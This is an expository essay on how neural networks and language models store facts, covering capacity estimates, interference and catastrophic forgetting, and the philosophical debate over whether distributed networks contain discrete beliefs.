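Nichani and colleagues then designed a task in which a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", appear among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the right answer. A single transformer layer can answer every question if either its attention weights or its MLP weights are numerous enough for the list of facts, so the same facts could be stored in either place. They also proved that, in a simplified model, training passes through a stage where the answer depends only on the relation. At that stage,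 a model asked for the capital of France would name some capital, not necessarily Paris, and what it had learned would apply to every fact about capitals.

An MLP can store facts in largely separate units. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built an MLP with three hidden units for each pair of a subject and an answer. Given any two of the subject, the relation and the answer, one of the three units supplies the missing item. Facts with the same subject and answer still share units. If Jack was born in Boston and also works there, the same three units store both facts. The scheme needs three million hidden units for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers.

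The number of possible lists sets a minimum size for a network that can store any one of them. With K keys and V possible values there are V^K different lists, and each needs a different setting of the weights. If every weight has b bits, the network needs at least K log₂V / b weights. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes MLPs whose size grows at this minimum rate for some sets of vectors. One part of the MLP turns each key into a short code for its value, and another expands the code into an output that scores highest with the right value. These MLPs needed between 5 and 150 times fewer weights than the construction of Nichani and colleagues.

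The best output for selecting a value can differ from the value itself. Suppose two values lie on a line at 1 and 2, and the output should select the value at 1. An output of 1 scores 1 with that value but 2 with the other, so it selects the wrong one. An output of −1 scores −1 with the value at 1 and −2 with the other, so it selects the right one. Dugan and colleagues devised a measure of how easily a set of values can be told apart in this way. It predicted very accurately how large an MLP had to be, both for MLPs they constructed and for MLPs they trained.

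They also replaced the whole MLP in a one-layer transformer with another that stored different facts. The transformer output the new facts accurately, and its prediction loss on other tokens rose by only about 3 per cent. So in a network designed for the purpose, a whole set of facts can be stored in a separate part of the network, whether or not the individual facts are stored separately from one another.

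### Facts in the embeddings

All these designs put the facts in attention or MLP weights and treat the keys as given. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let training adjust the keys as well. They trained a one-layer transformer on up to 65,536 unrelated facts, using 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations that each assigned attributes to subjects at random. With trainable embeddings, 128 numbers per subject were enough to memorize all the facts, whereas the model needed 512 with fixed random embeddings.

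The trained embeddings contained the answers. Each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, one for each relation, and a linear map could recover any of them. The MLP only selected the attribute for the relation in the question. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues altered the part of a representation that encoded one attribute. The model's answer for that relation changed to match, while its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same. The researchers also made up new facts and calculated embeddings for them without further training. With the MLP unchanged, the model answered many questions about these facts correctly.

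In this kind of memory, facts about different subjects have separate parts because each subject has its own embedding. Facts about the same subject share an embedding but have separate components and, judging by the interventions, largely separate roles. The total parameter count is no smaller than before, because the embedding table grows with the number of subjects.

When the embeddings were too short, between 78 and 84 per cent of the mistakes gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, as if the model had answered a question about someone's birthplace with their employer's location. The rate expected by chance was 0.37 per cent. In models with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, 39 per cent of mistakes were of this kind, against 84 per cent. So two networks can be equally accurate and still store the facts differently, and their errors help to reveal the difference.

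It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. A name like "Marie Curie" usually takes several tokens, so it has no single embedding, and the sum of attributes would have to form in the activations of a later layer. Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear maps could recover many attributes from such activations in five language models. They did not intervene on those activations, so the models may not use the recovered attributes.

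### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a version of this test in which each person's attributes amount to about 47.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's attributes would take up the equivalent of about 24 parameters, though they would not be stored in any specific set of 24.

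Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-type models on random data, which contain no regularities to learn, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How much do language models memorize?*). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers trained on random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 for a small set of extra weights added to a finished language model. Different tasks and ways of counting can explain some of the spread, so there is no single constant, but within each setup capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

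Capacity also depends on the amount of training. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of only 1 bit per parameter when a model had seen each fact 100 times rather than 1,000. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) adds that a model that has practiced memorizing random sequences needs to see a new one fewer times to memorize it.

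Crosstalk may also help explain why real language models get facts wrong. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. They modelled recall as a competition between a signal, which grows with how often a topic appears in the training data, and interference, which shrinks as models get larger. In 16 models of known size, parameter count and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy. This result is consistent with the interference account, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other explanations. A model might also do better on common topics just because it had more chances to learn them.

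### Capacity and the number of representations

The way a memory fails near its limit is better evidence that stored items share weights than the existence of the limit. A filing cabinet also has a limit, even though it stores each letter separately, but the letters inside remain readable when it is full. Hopfield found that adding too many patterns to his network makes all of them irretrievable, unless old ones are allowed to fade. This would be hard to explain if each pattern had its own weights.

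We can infer little from the limit about how a network divides up what it stores. The argument that storing one of V possible values for each of K keys takes at least K log₂V bits depends only on the number of possible lists, so it applies equally to a filing cabinet, a compressed file and a trained network. A network could reach that limit, or store an average of 2 bits per parameter, with a separate part for every fact or with weights that no one can divide into facts.

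Capacity experiments also begin with a list of items that researchers have made independent. Random facts are convenient because learning one doesn't help with learning another, so the number of facts is clear. Much ordinary knowledge is harder to count because it lies between a list of unrelated facts and a single rule. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude generalization from their measure of memorization, so their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't help count such knowledge.

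## Clark on why shared storage brings both generalization and interference

Shared weights are more useful when the stored items are related than when they are random facts. In *Associative Engines* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark attributed the appeal of connectionist models to "superpositional storage, intrinsic context sensitivity, and strong representational change".

Stich (1994) explains all three in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of the book. Superpositional storage is superposition in van Gelder's sense. Context sensitivity concerns activation patterns. One of Smolensky's networks, which represents scenes involving coffee, has no single pattern for coffee, because the pattern depends partly on the scene. Elman's network reads words in sequence and predicts the next one. Its pattern for the current word depends so much on the preceding words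 that every occurrence of a word has its own pattern.

Clark explains strong representational change by contrasting networks with a kind of learner that Jerry Fodor described. Fodor's learner starts with a stock of concepts, such as GREEN, SQUARE and ROUND, and rules for combining them. It learns a new category by testing hypotheses such as "green and square", so it can learn only categories that its original concepts can express. A network that starts with random weights has no such stock. Clark concludes that learning can change what the network can represent.

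In *Superpositional Connectionism* (1993), his reply to the critic Marinov, Clark grants that programs other than neural networks also learn from statistics and break concepts down into small features. One of his examples is ID3, a program that builds decision trees, which classify things by a series of questions such as "Does it have feathers?" Clark argues that even if a tree and a network classified every animal alike, they would still represent what they have learned in different ways, and that the difference shows best while they are learning and when they later train on something new. Someone can add a question to one branch of a tree without affecting the animals on the other branches, but further training of a network changes weights that it also uses for other animals.

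The order of training can matter too. According to Stich, Elman's networks mastered some problems only when the simple examples came first, and failed when simple and complex ones were mixed from the start. Stich doubts that this tells us much about children. Back-propagation is an implausible account of how brains learn, as Clark concedes in a footnote, so a trained network might recognize patterns much as a person does without having learned to in the same way. This is a reason to be cautious about using networks as models of people, but Clark's point about the networks themselves doesn't depend on whether they learn as people do.

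### How one change affects other answers

The delta rule changes each weight in proportion to the activation of its input unit. In a network without hidden units, training on item A therefore changes the output for item B by

learning rate × error on A × overlap between A and B,

where the overlap is the dot product of the two input patterns.

To put numbers on Hinton and colleagues' example of the two apes, suppose four input units encode chimpanzees as 1110 and gorillas as 1101, and the correct output is 1 for animals that like onions and 0 for the rest. All the weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. One training step on the fact that chimpanzees like onions raises the first three weights to 0.2. The output is then 0.6 for chimpanzees and 0.4 for gorillas, although the network has had no training on gorillas. The change for gorillas is an improvement if they like onions too,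 but an error if they don't, and one training step towards correcting that error lowers the output for chimpanzees from 0.6 to 0.44. The first step doesn't change the output for a parrot encoded as 0001, because that code has no overlap with the chimpanzee's.

Training can remove the conflict between the two apes if it keeps alternating between them. The weights then approach 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4, which give 1 for chimpanzees and 0 for gorillas. The weights largest in magnitude are on the units that distinguish the two. But if the trainer finishes with chimpanzees and then trains on gorillas alone until their output is 0, the output for chimpanzees drops from 1 to 0.56.

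Whether overlap helps depends on whether items with similar patterns need similar answers. Green (1994), another reviewer of *Associative Engines*, gives the example of a network for letter shapes in which the pattern for E is closer to the pattern for F than to the pattern for C. Clark calls such similarities semantic, which Green finds odd because the letters only look alike. A network that learned to pronounce letters from these patterns would tend to wrongly apply what it learned about E to F.

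### Rover, Fido and the typical dog

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, showed that shared weights can hold both a general pattern and particular cases. Their network had 24 units, each connected to all the others. Eight units encoded a dog's name and 16 its appearance. The delta rule adjusted the weights so that the network could complete a pattern from part of it.

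McClelland and Rumelhart imagined a boy who sees 50 dogs, each once and each with a different name. They represented the typical dog as a random series of +1s and −1s, and produced each dog's appearance by giving every element a 20 per cent chance of changing sign. After training, the network responded more strongly to the typical dog than to any distortion of it, though they had never deliberately included the typical dog in the training. The dogs' shared features had built up in the weights, while their individual peculiarities had largely cancelled out. The network had not linked the typical dog to any name, because the names had nothing in common.

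In another simulation, the boy repeatedly meets two particular dogs, Rover and Fido, and also sees unfamiliar dogs in the park, which his father calls "dog". After 50 rounds of training, the network could produce the right appearance from "Rover", "Fido" or "dog", and the right name from each appearance. Rover differed from the typical dog in only one of the 16 elements, but the network had developed strong weights from that element to the name units that distinguish "Rover" from "dog".

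Whether the general pattern or the particular cases dominate depends on the training examples. McClelland and Rumelhart also trained a version of the model on five strings of letters, all variations on one prototype. When each string differed from the prototype in two of its five letters, training improved the response to the trained strings by 0.29 and to the prototype by 0.24. When each string differed in only one letter, the response to the prototype improved more, by 0.28, compared with 0.24 for the trained strings.

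### Generalizing from separate traces

A memory can generalize in much the same way without storing anything in shared weights. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) described MINERVA 2, a memory that keeps a separate record, or trace, of every experience. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to the cube of its similarity to the cue, and the memory returns the sum of the activated traces.

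Hintzman made up three prototypes and stored three distorted examples of one, six of another and nine of the third, each with its category's name. Each example reversed 4 of its prototype's 13 features. Given only a category's name, the memory returned a pattern that resembled the category's prototype, which it had never stored. The pattern's average correlation with the prototype was 0.62 for the category with three examples, 0.73 for the one with six and 0.79 for the one with nine.

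If each trace responded in proportion to its similarity to the cue, this memory would be equivalent to one with shared storage. Each trace would contribute a copy of itself multiplied by its dot product with the cue. Apart from a constant factor, the sum of these copies equals the cue multiplied by a single matrix, which is the sum of every trace's outer product with itself. It would therefore be impossible to tell from the memory's responses to cues whether it still had the separate traces or only the matrix.

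Cubing the similarities breaks this equivalence. A trace with a similarity of 0.8 then counts 64 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.2, rather than four times as much. Hintzman argues that a memory has this flexibility because it combines its traces only at retrieval. But he adds that a memory with a single combined trace might behave quite similarly if some of its inputs stood for combinations of features.

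McClelland and Rumelhart acknowledged that models with separate traces would make the same predictions as theirs in most of their simulations. They preferred shared storage partly because it doesn't need more room for every new experience. Clark pointed out to Marinov that two systems that give the same answers may still differ in how they learn. Hintzman's model, which stores separate traces, copies each experience regardless of what it already holds, and a new trace never alters an old one. McClelland and Rumelhart's network learns from its errors, so a pattern it already reproduces well hardly changes the weights.

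### Forgetting how to add one

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen reported an experiment in which a network lost almost all its old answers as it learned new ones. According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, they trained the network on the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with two. Within five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth trial the network could not answer any of the original problems.

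People forget more gradually. French contrasts the network with volunteers in a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood. The volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs displaced the old ones only slowly, even though the two sets competed directly. The sums don't compete in this way, since 3 + 1 = 4 is compatible with 3 + 2 = 5.

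Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, note that the network learned all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen presented them in mixed order. So some settings of the weights give the right answers for both the ones and the twos, just as some do for both apes. Training on the twos alone led to a different setting because nothing in that training corrected errors on the ones.

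Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment and then tested whether the network had really lost the ones. They retrained it on the ones together with the threes, which it had never been trained on. Over the first 25 rounds, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A network that started from scratch learned the two sets equally easily, so the earlier training must have left something useful in the weights.

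Accuracy on the ones also recovered quickly, from 12.5 per cent to 86.3 per cent after three rounds of retraining. But this is weaker evidence that the network had retained them, because it did about as well on the threes during the first five rounds. Some of the rapid recovery may have come from what the network had learned about addition in general. French adds that later studies found cases where relearning after forgetting was not quick.

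Old items might survive better if a connection were more than a single number. In *Amnesia and Distributed Memory*, McClelland and Rumelhart considered patients who lose recent memories, keep older ones and often recover some of what they lost. This is puzzling if all memories share the same connections. They suggested that every experience adds new receptors to many shared connections, and that each receptor gradually becomes fixed. Until then, it needs a certain substance to work. A shortage of that substance would disable recent memories but not old ones, and some of the disabled memories would return when the substance was restored.

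In this model, memories share connections but not receptors, so they have separate parts at a finer scale. An ordinary artificial network has no such parts, because it stores only the total for each weight.

### Reducing the overlap

If shared weights cause forgetting, items that share less should interfere less. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) tested this by changing how a network used its hidden units. He measured the overlap between two activation patterns by taking the smaller activation at each unit and averaging over the units. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

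French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, taught it a twelfth, and counted how many cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. An ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. He then added a training step that slightly raised the activation of the most active hidden units and lowered the rest, so that each item depended mainly on a few units.

| Hidden units strengthened for each item | Average cycles to relearn an old association |
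|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Relearning time rose and fell roughly with the overlap, as French had predicted. Back-propagation barely changes the weights leading from a hidden unit whose activation is close to zero, so training on a new item has little effect on the weights from units that the item doesn't use. However, the network was tiny, and the added step changed how it learned as well as how much its patterns overlapped.

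French thought that some loss of generalization was inevitable. The entries in a look-up table don't overlap, so adding a new one leaves the old ones unchanged, but the table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain. His 1999 review describes a way to reduce this trade-off. When McRae and Hetherington pre-trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference. The network had already learned the regularities, so new items required little change. Pre-training also made its hidden patterns overlap less.

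### Interference between facts in language models

The same difficulty arises when developers fine-tune language models, that is, train finished models further on new material. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, trained models on facts about invented people and then fine-tuned them on new facts. The fine-tuning quickly corrupted the facts learned earlier.

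Training a model on a new fact can also make it use that fact where it doesn't belong. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues trained models on unusual short texts and found that the models began to use a text's key word in unrelated contexts. The effect was stronger when the model had assigned that word a lower probability before training. Two methods, one of which discards the largest weight changes, reduced the effect by 50 to 95 per cent, and the models still learned the new texts. So learning a fact is at least partly separable from spreading it too widely, even when both result from the same training step.

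A model that answers poorly after fine-tuning may still have the facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that the early steps of training on a new task often disrupt the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the old task, while much of that knowledge remains. They substantially reduced the problem by keeping the lowest layers fixed during later training. A test of interference between facts therefore needs to check whether a model can recover its old answers without relearning the facts.

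### What interference says about separateness

Interference can also occur between items stored separately. When Hintzman cued his memory model with a prototype to retrieve the category's name, the answer correlated only 0.58 with the correct name for the category with three examples. The model held perfect copies of the names, so the errors came from other traces responding to the same cue. A wrong answer alone is therefore not evidence of shared storage. McCloskey and Cohen's network does provide such evidence, because training on the twos changed the weights it used to answer the ones.

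Sharing weights still doesn't settle whether the contents are separate in other senses. In a linear associator, "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" can interfere while each has its own identifiable term in the matrix. Nor does the forgetting of the ones prove that they can't have a separate role. It shows that one way of teaching the twos disturbs them, but training on both sets together produces a network that knows the twos and keeps the ones. (Deliberate edits to a model's weights raise the same issue, since their side effects depend on the method.)

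Whether stored contents are separate representations also depends on what counts as a representation. Stich complains that Clark makes claims about representation in almost every chapter but never says what he means by the word. He asks which parts of a network represent anything, when in training they begin to do so, whether representation comes in degrees, and when a network misrepresents something. The answers matter for the retrained addition network. Before retraining, it got most of the ones problems wrong, yet its weights still contained something that helped it relearn them. If representing that 3 + 1 = 4 requires being able to give the answer, the network had lost many of these representations, but if it only requires usable information in the weights, the network may have kept them in a weakened form.

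Stich mentions a more radical suggestion by William Ramsey, that connectionist theories don't need the notion of representation. The formula for how training on one item changes the answer to another seems to support this, since it contains only errors, activations and a learning rate. Clark, who also defends ordinary talk about beliefs, could reply that the formula doesn't explain why the change is so often an improvement. Training on chimpanzees helps with gorillas because the two apes are alike and their patterns reflect that likeness. This explanation treats the patterns as representing the apes, but it doesn't show that the weights contain a separate representation of each fact about them.

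## Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that the items cannot be told apart

In their 1990 paper, Ramsey and colleagues used shared storage to argue that if certain neural networks are the right models of human memory, nobody has beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether the networks are the right models. Someone who is sure that people have beliefs can therefore accept the argument and reject the networks as models of memory. Stich had already suggested in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky, that such models might have much more revolutionary consequences than Smolensky thought.

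### Propositional modularity

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory committed to what they call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, in that a person can gain or lose one at a time and one can be at work while another is idle. They are also semantically interpretable, since each has a content that helps explain what it does, and causally active, since they produce other beliefs and, ultimately, behaviour.

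In the main example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. On the common-sense view, there is usually a fact about which of these happened, even though either belief alone would have been enough.

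Older models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network like Collins and Quillian's, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node for "Cats have paws" without changing the rest of the network. It also makes sense to ask which propositions a particular search activated, and a search can finish without reaching that node.

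The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. Their information is widely distributed over weights and biases, their individual hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols, and their designers offer them as models of thinking itself. A network that only modeled how brain tissue carries out a classical program would give no reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

Ramsey and colleagues limit their argument to "widely distributed" networks, by which they mean networks in which it isn't possible to isolate the representation of a particular proposition. By definition, then, the propositions stored in such a network have no separate representations in its weights. Whether any actual trained network is of this kind is a substantive question, and the only evidence they offer is two small networks they built.

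### Networks A and B

Network A, described above, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned to classify 16 statements as true or false. It also correctly classified some statements that weren't in its training set, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

The network needs hidden units because of how the words are coded. The code for "legs" is the code for "scales" with two more input units switched on, the two that encode "fins". Changing "scales" to "legs" by switching on these units must change the answer from no to yes for dogs and from yes to no for fish. Without hidden units, the two inputs would add the same amount to the total for both animals, so they couldn't change the answer in opposite directions. Hidden units let the effect of these inputs depend on which animal the statement is about.

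Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B the same way, on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Networks A and B, however, differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond systematically to the added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it is senseless to ask which features of Network B encode that proposition, or whether the proposition played a role when the network answered some other question.

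Two training runs can produce different weights for reasons unrelated to the added item, which weakens the comparison. For example, the four hidden units can appear in any of 24 orders without changing the network's answers, as long as each unit keeps its own weights and bias. Two networks that work in the same way could therefore look quite different when compared weight by weight.

One can also add "Fish have eggs" to Network A without retraining it. Its code switches on input units 9 and 10, which are off for all sixteen of the other statements. One can set the four weights leading from unit 9 so that each hidden unit receives the same total for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have gills". The network then answers yes to both, and its answers to the original sixteen statements stay exactly the same. The new proposition has four weights that none of the others use, and restoring their old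 values would remove it.

This shortcut depends on how the propositions happen to be coded, and it isn't available for "Cats have fins", which has no input unit to itself. But it shows that adding a proposition to a network like A need not change weights throughout the network, even if retraining usually does.

### Three claims that need separate support

Ramsey and colleagues move quickly between three claims about these networks. The most modest is that no part of Network A represents a single proposition. This claim is well supported because any weight that affects one of the sixteen trained answers also affects others.

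Ramsey, Stich and Garon also argue that, because every answer depends on so many shared weights, it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a given proposition played a causal role in producing one. This is a stronger claim than that no distinct part of the network represents each proposition, because items stored in the same weights might still make distinguishable contributions to them, as they do in a linear associator when one knows the keys.

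Ramsey and colleagues' remaining claim, which Jerry Fodor suggested to them, is that the networks storing the information that dogs have fur share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. Philosophers call a predicate projectable if it is fit for generalizations. Folk psychology generalizes about people who believe that dogs have fur, much as a biologist generalizes about mammals. Network A and Network B both store this information, and so would indefinitely many others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks are just a miscellaneous collection in connectionist terms.

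The networks do share at least one feature, since the input 11000011 00001111 produces an output above 0.9 in all of them. Ramsey and colleagues would presumably reply that this only restates what the networks do, and that a scientific kind needs a common feature that explains it. (Smolensky later looked for one in the weights.) Yet the lack of a common explanatory feature wouldn't prove that any one network fails to store its items separately. Two offices could keep the same letter in filing systems that have nothing interesting in common, and each could still have a separate folder for the letter.

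### Their replies to objections

Some critics doubted that we can learn anything about human memory from such small networks. A network trained on sixteen statements might not scale up to hundreds of thousands. It also doesn't learn as people do. A person can remember where the car keys are after being told once, whereas a network may need extensive retraining to take in one new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they were defending only a conditional claim, that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist. If the networks are bad models of memory, the conditional is true by default. This is logically correct, but a conditional that is true only because its "if" clause is false gives no one a reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

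Other critics accepted the networks as models and looked for discrete beliefs inside them. One suggestion was to identify the belief that dogs have fur with the activation pattern on the hidden units when the network receives that statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered with the kangaroo example, since beliefs last and activation patterns don't. They added that people hold a great many beliefs at once, while a network has at most one activation pattern at a time. (Whether patterns that cluster together can serve to distinguish contents is a separate question.)

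The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a belief might be something more durable, a disposition. Network A is disposed to produce a certain pattern whenever it receives "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last but denied that they can act separately. A network reacting to one statement also has dispositions to react to others, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to make sense of the idea that one of these contributed to the reaction while another did not. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are supposed to differ in this way.

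Network A is a poor test of that reply because it hardly makes inferences. It takes in a statement and outputs true or false, and never uses a stored belief about a hotel to reach a conclusion about a butler. The closest it comes to inference is its answer to a statement like "Cats have legs", which it derived from what it had learned about other statements. For that answer, one can at least ask whether the stored information that cats have paws contributed.

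Ramsey, Stich and Garon had the most trouble with the objection that the propositions might have a discrete encoding that nobody had noticed, much as a word processor might store sentences in a scattered form that an expert could still erase one at a time. They conceded that networks like theirs might contain a hidden encoding of this kind, that they had no argument close to ruling it out, and that the discovery of such an encoding would seriously undermine their case. They thought critics had to show that it was likely.

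### Applying the erasure test to Network A

Ramsey and colleagues did not try to erase a proposition from Network A, but we can work out what would happen without knowing the trained weights if we make one assumption.

The network has 73 adjustable numbers: 64 weights leading to the hidden units, four weights leading to the output unit, and five biases. For each statement, the gradient of the network's answer is the list of 73 rates at which the output would change as each number increased. A small change to the 73 numbers shifts each answer by approximately the dot product of the change and that answer's gradient. To shift only one of the sixteen answers, the change has to be at right angles to the other fifteen gradients but not to that answer's own gradient.

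For example, in a network with three adjustable numbers, the gradient for "Dogs have fur" might be (1, 1, 0) and the gradient for "Cats have paws" might be (0, 1, 1). Subtracting half of the cat gradient from the dog gradient leaves (1, 0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the cat gradient. Multiplying this by −0.02 gives a change of (−0.02, −0.01, 0.01). The change lowers the dog answer by 0.03 and leaves the cat answer the same, because its effects on the cat answer, −0.01 and 0.01, cancel.

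The same method works for any of the sixteen answers in Network A if their gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The network has 73 adjustable numbers, but only 29 independent directions of change can affect the trained answers. The sixteen codes vary in only six independent ways, three for the animals and three for what the statements attribute to them, so each of the four hidden units has six useful adjustments instead of 17. The output unit adds five more. Sixteen gradients in a 29-dimensional space are probably independent, though one would have to check this on the trained weights.

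The calculation is accurate only for small changes. Making the network forget that dogs have fur might mean lowering that output from above 0.9 to 0.5, which counts as neither true nor false. (An output below 0.1 would count as false.) This would take many small steps, with the gradients recalculated at each one. If the gradients remained independent throughout, the other fifteen answers could stay almost unchanged.

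Network A would then seem to pass the test that Ramsey and colleagues described, but too easily. The sixteen outputs of an untrained network with random weights can usually be adjusted one at a time in the same way. "Cats have legs" would probably pass as well, although the network never stored it as a separate item in training. The coding allows 21 combinations of an animal and an attribute, and even 21 gradients could be independent in 29 dimensions. So being able to change one answer alone shows that the network has spare parameters, not that it had stored that answer separately.

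In the word processor, someone who knows which addresses hold a sentence can erase it without knowing the other sentences. But to remove "Dogs have fur" from Network A, an editor has to calculate the change using the other fifteen statements, and a longer list of statements to protect would require a different change. The separation therefore comes partly from the editor's list, much as the −0.75 in the linear associator's dog term came from the cat key.

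The 13 spare directions give the editor many ways to remove "Cats have paws" while protecting the other trained answers. If the gradient for "Cats have legs" is independent of the other sixteen, some of these changes lower that answer too, and others leave it alone or raise it. The editor could choose the smallest change, but which one is smallest depends on how the editor measures distance between weight settings. The test therefore doesn't show whether the network used "Cats have paws" to infer that cats have legs, which is the kind of question Clouseau's case raises. Researchers who edit single facts in language models face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

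### Forster and Saidel's counterexample

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel took Ramsey and colleagues to be reasoning that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They presented a small network as a counterexample. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), describes it as a simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though each representation is spread out.

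An example with two weights, though much simpler than a network with hidden units, shows that the principle they attacked isn't true in general. Suppose the code for "Dogs have fur" is (1, 1) and should give an output of 3, while the code for "Cats have paws" is (1, −1) and should give 1. Weights of 2 and 1 do this, and they are the sum of a dog term, (1.5, 1.5), and a cat term, (0.5, −0.5). The network uses both weights when it receives the dog code, and both contain a contribution from the cat item. But the cat term adds 0.5 through one weight and subtracts 0.5 through the other, so it doesn't affect the output. Removing it leaves weights of 1.5 and 1.5, which still give 3 for the dog code but now give 0 for the cat code.

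In a rejoinder the same year, Ramsey argued that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is really both distributed and causally discrete. His argument fits "Fish have eggs", which can be added to Network A separately only because it can have four weights of its own. It is less convincing for the two-weight network, where the cat term is spread over every weight but can still be removed alone.

Ramsey could say that the cat term isn't a feature of the network, because here too only someone who knows the codes has a reason to divide the weights this way. If such a term still counts as a discrete state, the example shows that shared weights can hold discrete states, but it fails if a discrete state has to be visible in the weights without the codes. Even if such terms count, nobody has yet divided Network A into sixteen of them, and its hidden units make it doubtful that the terms' effects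 would simply add up.

Ramsey was more inclined to agree with his critics about projectability, and he revised the original paper's claim about it. The main remaining dispute is therefore over the claim about causes.

### Clark on beliefs without discrete inner causes

Andy Clark defended belief in two different ways. In the earlier defence, which Stich describes in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Clark accepted that individual beliefs cause things but denied that each must be a distinct state of the network. He held that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They wouldn't have called if they hadn't believed there was a crash, but they would still have called if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. So of these two beliefs, only the one about the crash caused the call, however much storage they share.

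Stich replied with an example in which Clouseau's belief about the train leads him to his conclusion while his belief about the hotel lies idle. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich points out that such cases are common, because people often have several reasons that would each be sufficient. Keeping the hotel belief idle while removing the train belief could repair the test, but this assumes that a single belief in a network can be kept idle, which Ramsey and colleagues deny.

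Clark's test has another difficulty when applied to Network A. To determine what the network would have answered without the information that cats have paws, one has to specify what the network would then be like. It could be Network A after one of the many selective changes described above, or a new network trained on the other fifteen statements. These networks may give different answers to "Cats have legs". The choice hardly matters in the case of the phone call, since any sensible way of removing a belief about cats leaves the caller's reaction to the crash intact.

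By the time of *Associative Engines*, Clark had gone further and denied that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. According to Stich's review, Clark borrowed Daniel Dennett's view that a believer is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On that view, even a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table, or a body that Martians control from a distance, would be a believer. Clark therefore added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept.

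Clark notes in *Dealing in Futures* that we use sentences to describe beliefs, but we also use them to describe how proteins fold, without concluding that proteins contain sentences. For Clark, to say what someone believes is to place them in a web of possible actions and responses, whose inner causes may be quite varied. Brain damage can produce isolated and unexpected deficits, which suggests that an ability with one everyday name depends on several specialized systems. The only vehicle of a belief may therefore be the whole organism in its surroundings, in which case it would be a mistake to search for the belief inside one network.

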